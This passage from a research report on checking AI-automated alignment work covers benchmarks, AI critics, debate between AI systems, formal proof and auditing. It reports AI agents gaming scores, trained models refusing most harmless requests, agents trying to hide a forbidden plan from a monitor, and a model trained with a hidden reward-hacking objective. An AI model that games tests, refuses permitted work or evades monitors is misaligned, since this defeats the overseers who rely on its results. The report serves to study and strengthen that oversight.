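A jailbreak benchmark is even easier to game, because a model that refuses every request never helps with a harmful one. The researchers therefore also measured how often the trained models answered harmless requests, and rejected methods that made them refuse too many. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 95.2% of the gap and the accepted ones 43.1%, so without this check the agents would have had an incentive to produce models that refuse too much. The most extreme method produced a model that answered only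 6% of harmless requests.

The researchers could add that measure because they had foreseen the problem. Some of their other safeguards were less precise. They rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but with a few hundred test questions they could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The models' ability to follow detailed instructions fell in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but every winning method still passed this check.

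The audits also suggest that a better benchmark score doesn't always mean better behaviour. On a ten-point scale where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. The agents' later progress on the benchmarks apparently didn't improve the deception score further. For prompt injection, the winner did slightly better than the middle method (2.1 against 2.5). Only four methods were audited for each of the two behaviours, so Chen and colleagues leave open whether the gains level off.

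#### Cheating by the agents

Claude models also checked the agents' records for cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck. In others, agents had imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the monitor. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported result.

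The study does not give a detection rate for this monitor, so 2.4% is best read as a minimum. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

In a smaller experiment, one model worked on a more capable one, as the plans for automated alignment require. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same kind of audit score used in this comparison, so the scores may understate the difference between its version and the released one.

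A benchmark can replace human review only if someone has already found a good way to measure the problem. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. In those cases, human judgement matters most in choosing the measures, a task that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise.

### AI critics

When a score is not enough to verify a piece of research, an AI critic can help a person review it by listing possible errors to check. The reviewer then only has to recognise each error, rather than find it.

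AI assistance can work well for human reviewers on limited tasks. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms, but notes that the tasks were relatively simple. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. With an AI assistant, they were more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time on each requirement. Those reviewers had a fixed list of things to check, whereas someone reviewing a new research result often doesn't know what could be wrong with it.

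AI critics find many planted errors in research papers. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 of 100 planted errors, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times did not find more errors, so using different models helped more than repeating one. The best system cost about four cents per planted error found.

The human time needed to check its comments would cost much more. The best system made 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 per paper. At two minutes per comment, a person would need about an hour and 40 minutes to check those on one paper, nearly as long as an ordinary review takes. Litvak did not measure how many comments were wrong, and some that did not match a planted error may have identified real faults in the original papers.

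However, critics also invent errors. Nguyen and colleagues released their review program to the public and collected votes on its comments. Users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked, but their most common complaints were about false alarms and trivial points. A reviewer who believes an invented objection may reject sound work, which raises *f* in the formula.

People and AI systems may also notice different problems. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a lead agent and several specialised agents on three experiments. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialised agents' errors. This may understate the person's ability because the agents sometimes found an error first. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person was more useful for judging whether the results made physical sense.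 In one case, the person noticed that the measurements had shifted towards one type of structure in the material, and the agents then found and corrected a bias in their data collection.

### Debate between AI systems

A critic's objection may itself be too technical for a reviewer to judge. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and can reply to each other's objections. A judge who knows less than they do then decides who is right. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than to expose. Debate is one of the best-known forms of scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge well unaided.

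Two recent studies compared debate with advice from a single AI system that argued for the wrong answer about half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 over several hundred sessions. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people across five experiments answered questions about less familiar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In both studies, judges chose between two answers before and after hearing the arguments.

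| Study and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, while a single adviser did not. Carro and colleagues found a 16-point gain, but the judges in the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished less than eight points above it. Combining the votes of several judges and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3%.

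Rahman and colleagues found that when judges began with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% of the judges still had the right answer at the end. A reviewer who reads one persuasive AI-written paper, with nobody to argue the other side, is in a similar position.

#### When the AI is usually right

In these experiments, a judge who always believed the single adviser would have been right about half of the time, so it was easy to do better than always trusting the adviser. A good AI researcher would be right much more often, so a judge would find it harder to do better than simply trusting it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that a model was correct most of the time but not always, and the first of their two studies used questions on which it was right 75% of the time.

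Recchia and colleagues tried two simple methods, and neither had an overall advantage. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but did not improve accuracy overall. In the second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

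These results do not directly test full debate, and the model, an early version of GPT-4, is now old. But they illustrate what debate must add to be useful. If an AI system is right 95% of the time, debate must help the judge find the 5% that is wrong without rejecting too much of the correct work.

#### AI systems as judges

Training an AI system through debate may take far more judgements than people could provide, so developers may also want weaker AI models as judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. But Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could have been chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

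They also had panels of AI judges discuss a debate before deciding. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion therefore tended to spread errors among copies of one model but correct them among different models.

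#### What debate assumes

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that simple forms of debate assume both sides really argue against each other. Even if they do, two copies of the same model may share a false belief that neither will challenge. The debaters also need access to the evidence. If both have only a paper's text, neither can show that its code selected features using the test data.

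The judge is another weak point in debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training models through debate made them less likely to exploit their scoring system, but its researchers still expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate has no good way yet to combine evidence that shares hidden assumptions, so a series of well-judged debates could still lead to a mistaken safety assessment.

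### Machine-checked proof

A computer can check a mathematical claim if someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program then tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if there is a gap. Nobody has to read the proof to trust it, so its length matters little, as does whether an AI system wrote it.

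In 2012 Georges Gonthier and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson odd order theorem, a result about finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The theorem was an early step towards classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof of that classification runs to more than 10,000 pages. Mathematicians declared it complete in the early 1980s, but one part, the quasithin case, had a gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004.

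Human experts had therefore missed real errors in a famous proof but were right that the theorem was true. The number of errors in a body of work is a poor guide to how many of its conclusions are false, as the many harmless leaks in machine learning papers also show. But only a complete check could establish that the errors in the proof did not matter.

A proof checker cannot verify that a theorem means what people think it means. Suppose a team proves that a monitoring program blocks every dangerous action by an AI agent, but defines a dangerous action as one that deletes files. Even if the proof is flawless, the agent could still send the files to a stranger. Contradictory assumptions are another risk because any statement follows from them, so the checker would accept a proof that the system is safe as well as a proof that it is not.

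People therefore still have to read the theorem, its assumptions and the definitions it uses. This is much less work than reading a long proof, and it is easiest when mathematicians have long agreed on what the theorem should say. There is no such agreement on how to define honesty or safety in an AI system.

Formal proof can make part of an argument extremely reliable, but most machine learning findings are not theorems and rest on assumptions about the world that people have to check. For example, a computer can confirm that no patient number appears in both the training and test sets, but not that the hospital gave each patient only one number or that doctors recorded a diagnosis before the outcome it is supposed to predict.

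### Testing the people who check

All these approaches still rely on human judgement somewhere, and there is little evidence about how good that judgement is in alignment research. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that researchers have paid strikingly little attention to the quality of the human judgements on which alignment training depends. The limits they list include people's limited attention and limited ability to verify work outside their expertise.

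*Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post about a paper by the same writer, describes a direct test of whether AI safety researchers catch errors. Experimenters would give them faulty outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them about the fault. If the researchers missed fairly simple flaws, there would be little reason to expect them to catch more complex ones.

The post's writer now thinks the proposed experiments mostly would not work in their current form, "for various reasons", and is no longer seriously working on them, but suggests that a similar approach might still succeed. Alternatively, researchers could skip the experiments, assume that people are quite bad at detecting flaws in AI outputs, and work on remedies. That is a reasonable precaution given the record of peer review, but it would not show which kinds of flaw people miss or whether a particular remedy works.

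#### The search for a planted objective

According to the post, the most similar attempt so far is an exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective.

Three of the four teams found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers. The successful teams used several methods, including searching the training data and using tools to examine the model's internal workings. The result fits the evidence from machine learning papers that checkers do much better when they can see more than the finished product.

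The exercise shows that skilled people with good access can find a serious planted fault, but it can't establish a general detection rate, because there was only one faulty model and the teams' task was to look for something wrong. Alignment researchers reading many AI-written reports each month would not know whether a given report contained a fault, and would have less time to look for one.

#### How large a test would have to be

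Measuring a detection rate takes many planted errors. If researchers found five out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81% (a 95% confidence interval). Narrowing the range to ten percentage points either side would take about 100 errors. To be 95% confident that researchers catch more than 95% of errors, an experimenter would have to plant at least 59, and the researchers would have to find them all (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). These calculations assume that each error is an independent test, so catching 59 errors of one kind would show only that researchers can catch that kind.

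The test would also need to include sound outputs. Ideally, researchers would receive all the outputs as part of their normal workload, since people who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual.

Choosing realistic errors is also difficult. The AI reviewers found nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so he had to make them subtler, partly by deleting information from the papers. He points out that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers. Researchers who do well on a test full of obvious mistakes might still miss the errors that AI systems actually make.

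Two reviewers who separately check the same AI-written papers can estimate the total number of natural errors from the overlap between their lists. Suppose the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so 15 is probably about half of the total, which would be 30. Together they found 25 different errors, leaving about five that neither noticed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The method works only if the reviewers miss errors independently. If both tend to overlook the same difficult errors, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.
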